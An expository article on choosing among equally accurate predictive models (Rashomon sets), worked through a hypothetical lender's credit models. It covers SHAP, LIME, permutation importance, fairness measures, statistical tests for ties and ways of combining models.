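# Using explanations to choose among equally accurate models

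## Equally accurate models and what an explanation can add

Machine learning produces predictive models by fitting them to past cases, such as loan applications with a record of who repaid. Developers usually judge models by their accuracy on held-out data, meaning cases not used in the fitting, and deploy the most accurate one. This works when one model is clearly more accurate than the rest, but often several models for the same task have the same accuracy, or differ by an amount too small to matter. These models can still approve different people, use different inputs and behave differently when conditions change. Models for one task are *tied* when their accuracy differs by no more than a tolerance the developer set in advance.

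When models are equally accurate, an *explanation* may help someone choose among them. An explanation is an account of what drives a model's outputs, usually a list of inputs with a weight for each. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) made an early case for this use. They trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. When they explained one of its predictions, the weight fell on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection, and because the held-out posts shared that quirk, the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem.

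The running example is a hypothetical lender that has trained three equally accurate models, A, B and C, to predict whether applicants will repay. Before deploying one, the lender has to consider discrimination law and whether next year's applicants will resemble last year's.

### The Rashomon set

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models can be about equally accurate. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses report the same facts about a crime but give very different accounts of what happened. His simplest example was linear regression. There are about 140,000 ways to pick five variables from 30 candidates, and many of the resulting equations generally come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman wrote out three such equations, and each would give a different list of important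 variables. The only variable that appears in more than one is the eighth, which is in the first and third.

Other kinds of model behaved the same way in his experiments. Removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

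Later researchers turned the effect into a set with a definition. Let F be a class of models, and let L(f) be the loss of a model f on the data, a number that grows with the model's errors. Write L* for the lowest loss that any model in F achieves, and ε for a tolerance. The Rashomon set, as Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, defines it, is then

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }

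A model belongs to the set if its loss exceeds the best model's loss by at most ε. The set depends on the model class, loss function and tolerance that the analyst chooses. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, instead measure the tolerance from a reference model, which can be the decision rule already in use. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, require models in the set to be close on every performance measure the developer cares about, since few developers select on loss alone.

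More data can sometimes distinguish between equally accurate models. Parikh attributes some of the multiplicity to small and noisy samples, and that part shrinks as the sample grows. Another part comes from unrecorded variables or from loss functions with several separate minima, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it. Developers add to the multiplicity through their own choices, for instance when they stop training early or restrict themselves to one type of model. A lender that doubles its file of old applications may therefore find its three models as close in accuracy as before.

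*Underspecification* describes the same problem as a property of the training process. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes a gap between what practitioners require of a model and what their pipeline enforces. The pipeline enforces accurate prediction on held-out data, but whether the model meets the practitioner's other requirements may depend on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data.

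Their team tested this by training fifty image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. All fifty performed practically alike on the standard test images. On some tests with blurred or pixelated versions of the images, accuracy varied between the models by orders of magnitude more than it did on the standard images. The team found a similar pattern in models that recognise skin conditions. Performance within groups of patients with a particular skin type varied across seeds, although overall performance was stable.

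Breiman tentatively suggested averaging the tied models instead of choosing one. Averaging makes predictions more stable and often more accurate. But *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), a comment on Breiman's paper, reports that when models vary a lot under stress tests, the average can do worse than the best single model. Averaging also gives the developer another model whose inner workings are unknown.

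### Two inputs, two models

A small invented example shows how a tie can hide a difference. A lender scores applicants on income, X1, and on a postcode score, X2. Both are normally distributed with mean zero and unit variance, and their correlation is 0.9. Two models are on offer, and each approves an applicant whose score is above zero:

m = 0.8·X1 + 0.2·X2

m' = 0.2·X1 + 0.8·X2

Suppose repayment depends equally on both inputs. Then swapping the names of the inputs turns one model into the other and changes nothing else, so the two must be equally accurate. They also mostly agree. Each score has variance 0.8² + 0.2² + 2(0.8)(0.2)(0.9) = 0.968, and the covariance between the scores is 0.932, so their correlation is about 0.963. Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation r have the same sign with probability 1 − arccos(r)/π, which is about 91% here.

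For the remaining 9% of applicants, the decision depends on which model the lender happened to pick. Take someone whose income is 0.3 above average and whose postcode score is 0.2 below average. Model m gives a score of 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.20, so the lender approves the application. Model m' gives 0.06 − 0.16 = −0.10, so the lender refuses it. If repayment followed the sign of X1 + X2 exactly, each model would be right about 96% of the time, and the two would never be wrong about the same person. Each model would be wrong in half of the cases where they disagree.

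The example adapts a set-up from Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. They argue that an explanation should change when the model's internal mechanism changes, even if the predictions stay nearly the same. This seems clearly right for choosing between models, because an explanation that was identical for m and m' would be useless to the lender.

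### Four models with one fit

In *Performance is not enough*, Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues (2023) gave a clearer demonstration, which they named the Rashomon quartet. They simulated 1,000 observations with three inputs, each pair correlated at 0.9, and generated the outcome from only the first two, as sin((3·x1 + x2)/5) plus noise. Then they fitted a linear model, a decision tree, a random forest (many trees whose predictions are averaged) and a neural network. On a separate test set, all four had an R² (the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions account for) of 0.729 and a typical error (RMSE) of 0.354.

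To see what each model had learned, they plotted partial dependence profiles, which show a model's average prediction as one input varies and the others keep their usual spread. The decision tree used only x1. In the linear model, the coefficient on x1 was more than three times that on x2, and the coefficient on x3 was small, negative and statistically insignificant. The random forest used all three inputs, and x1 had about twice as strong an effect as either of the others. In the neural network, x1 and x2 mattered equally, and the effect of x3 changed direction along its range. The confidence intervals around the profiles barely overlapped, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

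The forest gives weight to x3, which has no role in producing the outcome, because each tree sees a random selection of the inputs and x3 is a good stand-in for x1 when x1 is absent. An explanation that lists x3 as important therefore describes the forest correctly but is misleading about what produces the outcome. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that scientists cannot tell from the fit which of many equally good models generated their data. A lender choosing a model has an easier task because it only needs to know about the models themselves.

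Biecek and colleagues engineered the quartet. They shaped the data to suit each type of model in turn, and controlled the random seeds until the fit statistics agreed to the third or fourth decimal place. The quartet proves that such a tie can exist, but doesn't show how common ties are. Finding that out requires real data and a measure, usable with any model, of how much the model relies on an input.

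### Methods of explanation

*Permutation importance* is such a measure. The analyst shuffles one input's values among the cases, which removes its information about the outcome, and records how much the loss grows. Fisher and colleagues divide the loss after shuffling by the loss before. A ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the input, and a ratio of 2 means that shuffling the input doubles the loss. In the two-input example, if the outcome is the average of X1 and X2 plus noise with variance 0.5, and the loss is the squared error, shuffling income multiplies the loss of m by about 3.4 and shuffling the postcode score multiplies it by about 1.2. For m' the two figures are swapped.

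In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made this measurement on a credit dataset that the scoring company FICO released for a competition. Four of their models appear below, with the ratio for three of the 23 inputs.

| Model | Test accuracy | External risk estimate | Credit inquiries in last six months | Revolving credit burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
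| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The accuracies are uncertain by about two percentage points, so it is hard to rank the four models by accuracy. However, they clearly differ in how much they rely on particular inputs. Shuffling the revolving credit burden raises the logistic regression's loss by 23% but does not change the additive model's loss. The tie arose in ordinary lending data that nobody designed to produce one. Permutation importance is less reliable when inputs are correlated, because shuffling creates applicants who rarely exist, with high incomes and very low postcode scores, and the model's behaviour on them affects the result.

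Permutation importance describes a model as a whole, whereas *LIME*, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, explains one prediction at a time. It makes many altered copies of the case (for a text, by deleting words at random) and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, using a limited number of inputs and giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. Its coefficients are the explanation. They hold only near the chosen case, so an input that matters there may matter little elsewhere. An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the model uses. If the model's behaviour is strongly curved even close to the case, no linear explanation will be faithful to it.

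*SHAP* also explains single predictions, and it rests on an idea from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, let the inputs be the participants and the prediction the proceeds. Write v(S) for the prediction one would expect if one knew only the inputs in a set S. With M inputs in all, the SHAP value of input i is

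φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In words: reveal the inputs one after another, note how far the expected prediction moves when input i appears, and average that movement over all possible orders. The values for a case always add up to the prediction minus a baseline, the prediction one would expect knowing nothing.

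Two inputs have only two possible orders, so the sum is short. We use model m, a baseline of 0, and the applicant from before, whose income is 0.3 and postcode score is −0.2.

1. Reveal income first. Since the correlation is 0.9, the expected postcode score is 0.27, and the expected prediction rises from 0 to 0.8(0.3) + 0.2(0.27) = 0.294. Revealing the postcode score then brings it down to the actual 0.20, a change of −0.094.
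2. Reveal the postcode score first. The expected income is −0.18, and the expected prediction falls to 0.8(−0.18) + 0.2(−0.2) = −0.184. Revealing income then lifts it to 0.20, a change of +0.384.

Averaging the two orders gives (0.294 + 0.384)/2 = 0.339 for income and (−0.094 − 0.184)/2 = −0.139 for the postcode score. These add up to 0.20, as they should.

Much practical use of SHAP takes a shortcut and treats the inputs as independent. For a linear model each value is then just the weight times the input's distance from its mean. The two versions give different numbers for the same applicant:

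| Model | Score | Income, correlation kept | Postcode, correlation kept | Income, treated as independent | Postcode, treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | 0.20 | 0.339 | −0.139 | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| m' | −0.10 | 0.186 | −0.286 | 0.06 | −0.16 |

Both versions put income first for m and the postcode score first for m', so either would tell the lender which model is which. They part company over a model that gives income a weight of 1 and ignores postcodes altogether. Treating the inputs as independent, the postcode score gets exactly 0. With the correlation kept, it gets −0.09, although the model never reads it. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing up the prediction has a short list of desirable properties, but, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, that proof leaves open the choice of v. Anyone who wants to know whether a model uses a forbidden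 input should find out which version produced the chart in front of them. (Different methods can also disagree about the same prediction, a problem large enough to need its own treatment.)

An alternative to all three methods is to deploy a model simple enough to read. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, sort such models into those based on feature weights, rules, or comparison with example cases. On the FICO data, Rudin and colleagues found a decision tree with seven leaves (possible end points) that reached about 72% accuracy, matching the boosted trees and the neural network. A loan officer could check it by hand. They argue that where outcomes are noisy, as in lending, the Rashomon set is usually large enough to contain a model like this. Their evidence comes from data in tables, where it is fairly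 strong, and does not carry over to images or free text.

### Two measures of fairness

The lender can learn some of what it wants to know without an explanation. The *adverse impact ratio*, for example, is the approval rate of a group protected by discrimination law divided by the approval rate of a reference group. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. *What is Disparate Impact Testing* (2023), a guide for lenders from the consultancy Charles River Associates, gives an example in which a model approves 20% of the protected group and 25% of the reference group, a ratio of 0.8.

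*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) first defines equalized odds, which requires a model to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group. For a lender, these are the share approved among applicants who would repay and the share approved among those who would default. *Equal opportunity* is less strict and requires only the same true positive rate, so it concerns only the applicants who would repay.

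The two measures can conflict. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) gives an example in which one group has a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.2, while both rates are 0.4 for the other group. If 40% of the applicants in each group would repay, the model approves 40% of each group (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.4 for the first), and the adverse impact ratio is a perfect 1. But an applicant who would repay has a 70% chance of approval in the first group and a 40% chance in the second. Equal opportunity is also harder to measure, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

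### Outputs and mechanism

Accuracy, the adverse impact ratio and equal opportunity are all *output criteria*. They depend only on which decisions the model makes for which people, so the lender can compute them for A, B and C without knowing how the models work. An explanation adds nothing to these figures and might distract from them. Other requirements are *mechanism criteria*, which concern how the model reaches its decisions. For example, it must not use sex, or must not treat a postcode as a substitute for race.

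The division follows *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022), which distinguishes equally accurate models that give different predictions from those that differ in their internal process. It cites two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions on every point in the data, although the explanation for one rested on gender and the explanation for the other on income and tax payments. No criterion computed from their outputs on that data could separate the two, but a lender would presumably care a great deal which one it deployed, provided the explanations were faithful.

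Black and colleagues note that two models with different decision processes must differ on some possible input, even if no such input occurs in the available data. A difference in mechanism is therefore a difference in outputs on cases the lender does not have but may see later. In the two-input example, suppose that postcode scores lose all connection with income, and that repayment comes to depend only on the sign of income. Model m would then be right about 92% of the time and model m' about 58%, although accuracy on the original data could not have distinguished them.

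A lender that foresaw this change could simulate it and measure the result directly, which would be better evidence than any list of weights. But the lender can't simulate every possible change. An explanation showing that m' relies on the postcode score gives the lender a reason to try this change first.

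## Collecting candidates and deciding which are tied

An ordinary training run produces only one model, which leaves a lender with nothing to choose between. There are several ways to produce more, and each finds models in a different part of the Rashomon set.

### Ways to collect candidates

The easiest way to collect candidates is to retrain with something changed, such as the random seed, the order of the data, the sample of past cases or the list of permitted inputs. This produces many models quickly, but they may all make much the same decisions. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this on hospital data in *Allocation Multiplicity*. Their models predicted which patients would have at least two chronic illnesses in the coming year, and a care programme then enrolled the 250 of 1,000 patients with the highest predictions. For each method, they kept the models whose validation loss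 was within 0.01 of the best and counted how many different groups of 250 these models picked.

| What varied between candidates | Models within the tolerance | Different groups of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted inputs (short scoring systems) | 1,674 | 502 |
| Resampled training data | 997 | 997 |
| Order of the training data | 959 | 75 |
| Network weights, deliberately perturbed | 999 | 54 |

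Reordering the data, which has much the same effect as changing the seed, gave almost a thousand models but only 75 selections. A lender that tries a thousand seeds may therefore have searched less widely than it thinks. Resampling searches more widely but needs a full training run for every model. However many models a lender finds by retraining, it can't draw definite conclusions from them about the ones it missed.

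Complete enumeration finds every model in a chosen class whose loss is low enough to count as tied. For small decision trees and for rule lists (chains of if-then rules), algorithms do this by building models piece by piece and dropping a partial model once no completion of it could have a low enough loss. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon Sets* that the list can become too long to compute or store. It also covers only the chosen class, so the lender learns nothing about neural networks from a full list of small trees.

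Sampling draws members of the set at random, which shows what a typical one looks like. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) samples from the largest possible set, which contains every way of assigning "approve" or "refuse" to N recorded applicants without losing more than ε in expected accuracy. The method starts from an estimate of each applicant's probability p of repaying. The most accurate rule approves whenever p is above 0.5. Reversing one of its decisions lowers the expected number of correct decisions by |2p − 1|, which is 0.1 for an applicant with p = 0.55 and 0.8 for one with p = 0.9. An assignment belongs to the set if its reversals lower that number by no more than εN in total. The sampler goes through the applicants repeatedly. For each one, it chooses "approve" or "refuse" with equal probability if a reversal would keep the total within εN,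 and otherwise keeps the most accurate rule's decision.

However, ordinary training would never produce many of these assignments. Langlade and colleagues object that limits on fairness computed this way can be arbitrarily loose for any particular class of models. Dai and colleagues answer that a company could still reach the assignments by randomising some decisions or using a different cut-off for each group. That is true, but separate cut-offs by race or sex are legally contentious.

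The last option is to train under a fairness constraint. Langlade and colleagues first use an optimisation program to find the lowest loss that any model in the class can achieve. The program then finds the model that most favours one group, while keeping the loss within ε of the lowest and capping the model's size. Repeating the second search for the other group gives the opposite end of the range, and the program proves that no model in the class lies outside it. This method suits a lender that wants a fairer model. It finds only the two extremes on one measure, though, so a lender that wants to know how stable its decisions are would learn more from resampling.

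### Setting the tolerance

The tolerance is how much accuracy the lender would give up in exchange for some other advantage, so setting it is first a business decision. On 10,000 applicants, one percentage point means 100 more wrong decisions, and the lender can put a price on those. If a default costs far more than a lost customer, the tolerance should apply to expected cost instead of accuracy. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) sets the tolerance from the loss of a benchmark model. A lender could use its current model as the benchmark, since it has already accepted that model's loss.

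Published tolerances can be misleading. Langlade and colleagues define the tolerance of a 1% Rashomon set as 1% of the difference between the best achievable loss and the loss of a rule that gives everybody the most common answer. If those losses were 15% and 22%, the set would admit models with a loss of up to 15.07%. In their samples of 500 cases, the extra 0.07 percentage points would amount to about a third of one case, so the set would allow no extra errors.

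A wider tolerance admits far more candidates. For a German credit dataset of 1,000 applicants, Dai and colleagues calculate that widening the tolerance from 0.5 to 2 percentage points enlarges their set from about 5 × 10⁶⁵ assignments to about 6 × 10¹¹⁹. They also prove that in large datasets nearly all members use up the whole tolerance, so picking at random from the wider set lowers accuracy by about two points. The linear models they trained lost less accuracy, using on average about 40%, 15% and 2% of the tolerance on three datasets.

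The lender has to set the tolerance before it sees the candidates. Otherwise, someone could widen it to include a model they prefer or narrow it to exclude one they don't want.

### Testing whether A, B and C are tied

Suppose the lender has decided on one percentage point. It tests its three models on 10,000 held-out applicants, 8,000 from the reference group and 2,000 from the protected group. Model A is right about 84.1% of them, B about 84.0% and C about 83.8%. (These figures, like all those for the lender, are invented.)

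A and C make the same decision on 9,300 applicants. There they are right together or wrong together, so only the other 700 bear on the gap between them. A is right on 365 of these and C on 335. If the two were equally accurate, each of the 700 would be like the toss of a fair coin, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √700, or about 26.5. The actual difference is 30, which gives

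z = 30/√700 ≈ 1.1

Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four. This is McNemar's test, and by the usual standard (z above 1.96) the difference between A and C is not significant.

A non-significant difference does not prove a tie. The data are compatible with a gap of zero but also with many other gaps, and if the test set is small enough, with almost any gap. With 1,000 applicants and 70 disagreements, a gap of 1.5 points would give z = 15/√70 ≈ 1.8, which is still not significant. A lender could therefore make its models appear tied by testing them on fewer people.

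The lender can treat two models as tied if the data rule out an accuracy gap larger than its tolerance of one point. The gap between A and C is 0.3 points with a standard error of 0.26, so a 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7 points. The whole interval is within one point of zero, so the lender can treat A and C as tied. With a tolerance of half a point, the same data would not have settled whether they were tied. B's accuracy is between theirs, and it passes the same check against both unless its predictions differ from A's or C's for more than about 2,300 applicants.

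### How much tied models differ in fairness

Dai and colleagues asked whether searching for a fair model is worthwhile or whether any accurate one will do. They used three standard datasets: German Credit, the Adult census data on incomes (46,443 people) and the Heritage Health data (184,308 records). For tolerances of up to two percentage points, they compared the fairest assignment in the set with 950 random draws and with logistic regressions trained under varying settings. They measured fairness by the difference between two groups in the rate of favourable predictions.

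On the German and Health data, the search removed the difference and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. On the Adult data, removing the difference lowered accuracy by slightly more than two points. Random draws were much less effective. They worked best on the German data, where taking the fairest of 40 draws at a tolerance of two points would cut the difference by 46%. On the Health data they achieved little, although the logistic regressions did somewhat better.

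Fairness can improve with little loss of accuracy because reversing a close call adds only a small fraction of an expected error. With 1,000 applicants, a tolerance of half a percentage point allows five more expected errors. Reversing an applicant with p = 0.55 adds 0.1, so 50 such applicants can be reversed. A deliberate search makes only reversals that narrow the gap between the groups, while a random draw reverses close calls in both directions, so much of the effect cancels out.

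This makes a strong case for searching deliberately, but it is weaker evidence of how much a particular lender would gain, because the search could use any assignment. Langlade and colleagues searched only models that somebody could deploy. They used records of credit card customers in Taiwan and scoring systems, which add up a few whole-number points per applicant. Among systems with at most 15 non-zero coefficients and within 1% of the best (by their definition), some predicted default up to 16.0 percentage points more often for women than for men, and others up to 5.9 percentage points less often. For decision diagrams, a more flexible relative of decision trees, the range was from 27.9 percentage points more often to 19.3 less often.

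These figures are averages over five samples of 500 people, measured on the same people the models were fitted to. The ranges narrowed when the team trained models on larger samples. Some of the spread therefore arises because a small sample constrains a model less, and a lender with tens of thousands of records should expect a narrower range.

The small samples also matter for their conclusion that discrimination against women is certifiably inevitable with at most nine coefficients and a tolerance of 10%. Under those limits, even the scoring system most favourable to women predicted default for them 0.9 points more often than for men, on average across the five samples. But the standard deviation was 10.8 points, so in at least one sample some model must have predicted default more often for men. The proof is valid for each sample but doesn't extend to the population of customers.

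Both studies use data that include everyone's outcome. A lender knows the outcome only for the loans it approved, and Coston and colleagues built their method for this situation. They assume that among applicants with the same recorded data, approval is unrelated to whether the person would repay. The analyst can then use funded applicants to estimate how similar refused applicants would have repaid, and can estimate the range of disparities across all the good models. They tested the method on 7,414 loan applications, with partly simulated outcomes because nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid. The range can also be used to audit a model already in use. If an equally accurate model has a much smaller disparity, the need for accuracy cannot justify the current disparity.

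The assumption fails if loan officers relied on something missing from the file, such as an impression from an interview. The lender's accuracy figures depend on a similar assumption. The lender could be sure that A is right for 84.1% of the 10,000 applicants only if all of them had received loans.

### Selection by luck

A lender that uses these differences by training many tied models and keeping the one that measures fairest will tend to overestimate that model's fairness. Each measurement has an error, and the selection favours models whose errors make them look fairer. An approval rate of 60% measured on 2,000 people has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/2,000), or about 1.1 percentage points. Suppose the lender trains 50 equally fair models whose errors are independent and of this size. The highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above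 the mean, so the protected group's approval rate under the selected model would look about 2.5 points higher than it is, by luck alone. With 10 models the overestimate would be about 1.7 points, and with 1,000 about 3.6.

Real candidates share much of their error, because the lender measures them on the same applicants and their predictions mostly agree. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9, the winner of 50 would look only about 0.8 points better than it is. The lender rarely knows this correlation, so it should measure the winner on a fresh test set that played no part in training or selection, instead of trying to estimate the luck and subtract it from the winner's score. If the lender dislikes the result and goes back for another candidate, the test set is no longer fresh.

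The evidence on whether fairness gains last is mixed. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which models chosen as less discriminatory on training or validation data became more discriminatory in use. Dai and colleagues set cut-offs for each group on one part of the Adult data and found that the improvement carried over to another part. These findings are compatible, because picking the best of many models using data on a small protected group leaves much more room for luck than adjusting two cut-offs on a large dataset. Both parts of the Adult data also came from the same population, while next year's applicants may come from a different one.

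### Applicants whose result depends on the choice

A is right about only 52% of the 700 applicants on whom it disagrees with C, so for this group the choice between the two models is close to random.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure the problem one person at a time. They define *self-consistency* as the probability that two models from the same training process, each fitted to a different sample of the data, make the same decision about a person. If B₁ of B models decide one way and B₀ the other, the estimate is

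1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

A self-consistency of 1 means that the models fully agree on a case, and about 0.5 means that they split evenly. Researchers trained 101 random forests on resampled versions of COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants used to predict reoffending. About half of the test cases had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning at least 19 of the 101 forests differed from the majority. Nearly a quarter had scores close to 0.5. The usual fairness figures did not reveal this disagreement, since average error rates differed relatively little between racial groups. On an older version of the Adult data, decisions about men were less stable than decisions about women.

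People near the cut-off are the most likely to have their decisions changed by the choice of model, and a wider tolerance affects more of them. In the German data, Dai and colleagues found that at a tolerance of two points, a typical member of the set reversed 12% of the most accurate rule's decisions. Searching for a fairer model also changes who is affected. At a tolerance of 0.4 points, the search removed the difference in approval rates. It reversed 11.6% of decisions about women and 3.3% of those about men, while random draws reversed 6.2% and 5.1%. Dai and colleagues count this as a further inequity, which seems too harsh, because in the group with the lower approval rate the search only turns refusals into approvals.

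There is some dispute over whether such decisions are arbitrary. Jain and colleagues think they are not, because any model in the Rashomon set serves the decision-maker's purpose. They worry more that if every lender uses the same model, the same people will be refused everywhere. A single lender can check how many of the 700 belong to the protected group. That group makes up a fifth of the applicants, so its proportionate share would be about 140. A much larger number would mean that the choice between A and C mainly affects that group.

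### Combining models instead of choosing

The lender could also use several models instead of choosing one. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, compared ways of doing this on four datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. They trained a mixed pool of models, kept the 25 with the lowest error on validation data, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. Averaging the 25 predictions was between 1% and 4% more accurate than picking a model at random for each person. But the best single model was more accurate than averaging on three of the four datasets, by 0.4%, 0.4% and 2.6%, and slightly less accurate on the fourth.

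On the travel-time dataset, which had the largest gain, the best model was about 7% more accurate than a typical member of the 25, so the models were hardly tied. Keeping a fixed number of top models doesn't limit how much worse than the best they can be, as a tolerance does, so a lender that averages its top 25 may be diluting a good model with worse ones.

Haghighat and her co-authors propose *reconciliation* as an alternative to plain averaging. The procedure takes the two models that differ most and finds the cases where one gives clearly higher predictions. It checks which model did worse on those cases and shifts that model's predictions towards the actual outcomes and the average of all the models. It keeps the correction only if the error falls, then moves on to other pairs. This reduced the share of predictions on which pairs of models differed noticeably by 91% to almost 100%. Accuracy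 changed by −0.7% to +2.6% compared with averaging. However, if all 25 models misjudge the same applicants in the same way, the procedure can't correct the error, because it only acts where models disagree.

Cooper and colleagues prefer an ensemble that abstains when self-consistency is low. They report that this improves accuracy, although leaving out the hardest cases should improve it somewhat anyway. They also found that predictions on most standard fairness benchmarks are close to fair after accounting for arbitrariness, even without a fairness method. If they are right, some of the unfairness measured in individual models is due to instability.

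For the lender, abstaining would mean sending the 700 files, 7% of the applications, to a loan officer. That may be a manageable number, but the officer's decisions might be no more consistent than the models'.

### Good selections that the models miss

All these methods start from the models in the set, and Jain and colleagues argue that this is too narrow when the number of places to give out is fixed. Suppose ten people apply for five places, six of the ten are qualified, and a model picks four qualified people and one unqualified person. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six qualified people and 4 ways to choose one of the other four, so 60 different selections are equally good. With 100 applicants, the number can exceed 10¹⁹. Tied models produce few of these selections because they tend to rank the same people at the top.

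In the hospital data, with 250 places for 1,000 patients, between 10% and 30% of qualified patients got no place under any model in the sample. The team also compared how ill the selected Black patients were with how ill the selected White patients were, as a ratio. A ratio above 1 means that Black patients had to be sicker to get a place. The lowest ratio among the models' selections was between 1.12 and 1.19, depending on the method, but an equally good selection existed with a ratio of 0.86.

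But they constructed that selection using which patients became ill, which no hospital knows when it allocates places. The comparison therefore shows how much the models miss, which is more than any decision-maker could recover with the data available at the time. They also propose a more practical partial lottery, which gives three quarters of the places to the patients with the highest predictions and fills the rest by a weighted draw from those ranked next. This lowered the share of qualified patients among those selected by only about one percentage point. The gain in fairness was also small, with a lowest ratio of 1.11 against 1.12 for the best of the other methods. The lottery made more difference with 500 places, when two draws treated the same patient alike 89% of the time, compared with at least 95% for two tied models. A lender with a fixed sum to lend could run such a lottery among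 borderline applicants, but one that funds everybody above a cut-off has no fixed number of places to draw for.

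## Choosing for fairer outcomes

The lender's three models are equally accurate, so the lender can choose among them based on fairness. It starts by counting how many of the 10,000 held-out applicants each model approves.

| Model | Reference group approved | Protected group approved | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 42% | 0.70 |
| B | 60% | 43% | 0.72 |
| C | 60% | 51% | 0.85 |

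Model C approves 1,020 of the 2,000 protected applicants, and model A approves 840. Chance is unlikely to explain this lead. If the three models were equally fair, chance would make the best-looking one appear only about 0.9 percentage points better than it is, and C leads the other two by at least eight points. The one-point difference between A and B could easily be chance.

A and C disagree on 700 applicants. Both models approve the same number of reference applicants, but C approves 180 more protected ones. At least 180 of the 700 must therefore belong to the protected group, compared with a proportionate share of 140.

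The lender did all of this using only the decisions and each applicant's group, without any explanations. If the adverse impact ratio is the only criterion left, it can choose C now and confirm the result on new applicants. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports that lenders often use 0.8 as a benchmark and that some firms prefer 0.9 internally. C meets the 0.8 benchmark but falls short of 0.9.

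Differences this large occur between real models of similar accuracy. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes retraining experiments in which the highest and lowest disparate impact were often about 20% apart, while the best and worst performance were almost always less than 5% apart. These experiments also used small datasets, which tend to exaggerate the spread.

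The ratio depends on the cut-off for approval. Blattner and her co-authors compared two credit models, each with a cut-off chosen to target a 5% default rate among approved applicants. The ratio was 0.81 for a neural network and 0.73 for a boosted-tree model. But their standardised mean differences (the gap between the groups' average predictions, divided by the predictions' standard deviation) were almost equal, at 0.55 and 0.57. A lender should therefore measure the ratio at the cut-off it will use, and at nearby ones if the cut-off may move.

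### Splitting the gap by input

The approval counts do not reveal why A and B approve so few protected applicants. SHAP values can help here, because the baseline φ₀ and one value per input add up to the score of each applicant x:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁(x) + … + φ_M(x)

Now average both sides over the reference group (E_R) and over the protected group (E_P), and subtract. The baseline is the same for everyone, so it cancels:

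E_R[f] − E_P[f] = Σ ( E_R[φᵢ] − E_P[φᵢ] )

The left side is the gap in mean score, and the terms on the right are each input's contribution, which sum exactly to the gap. Lundberg proposed this decomposition in 2020, according to *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), and *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) developed a version for the gap in approval rates.

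For a linear model with inputs treated as independent, an input's part of the gap between the groups' average outputs is its weight times the difference between the groups' averages on that input. If the postcode score had a weight of 0.14 per standard deviation and the groups were half a standard deviation apart on it, its part would be 0.07. So an input has a large part only if it has weight in the model and the groups differ on it.

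The lender's split looks like this. (The application channel is the route by which someone applied, such as a branch, an app or a broker.)

| Input | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Application channel | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Income | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Payment history | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Gap in mean score | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

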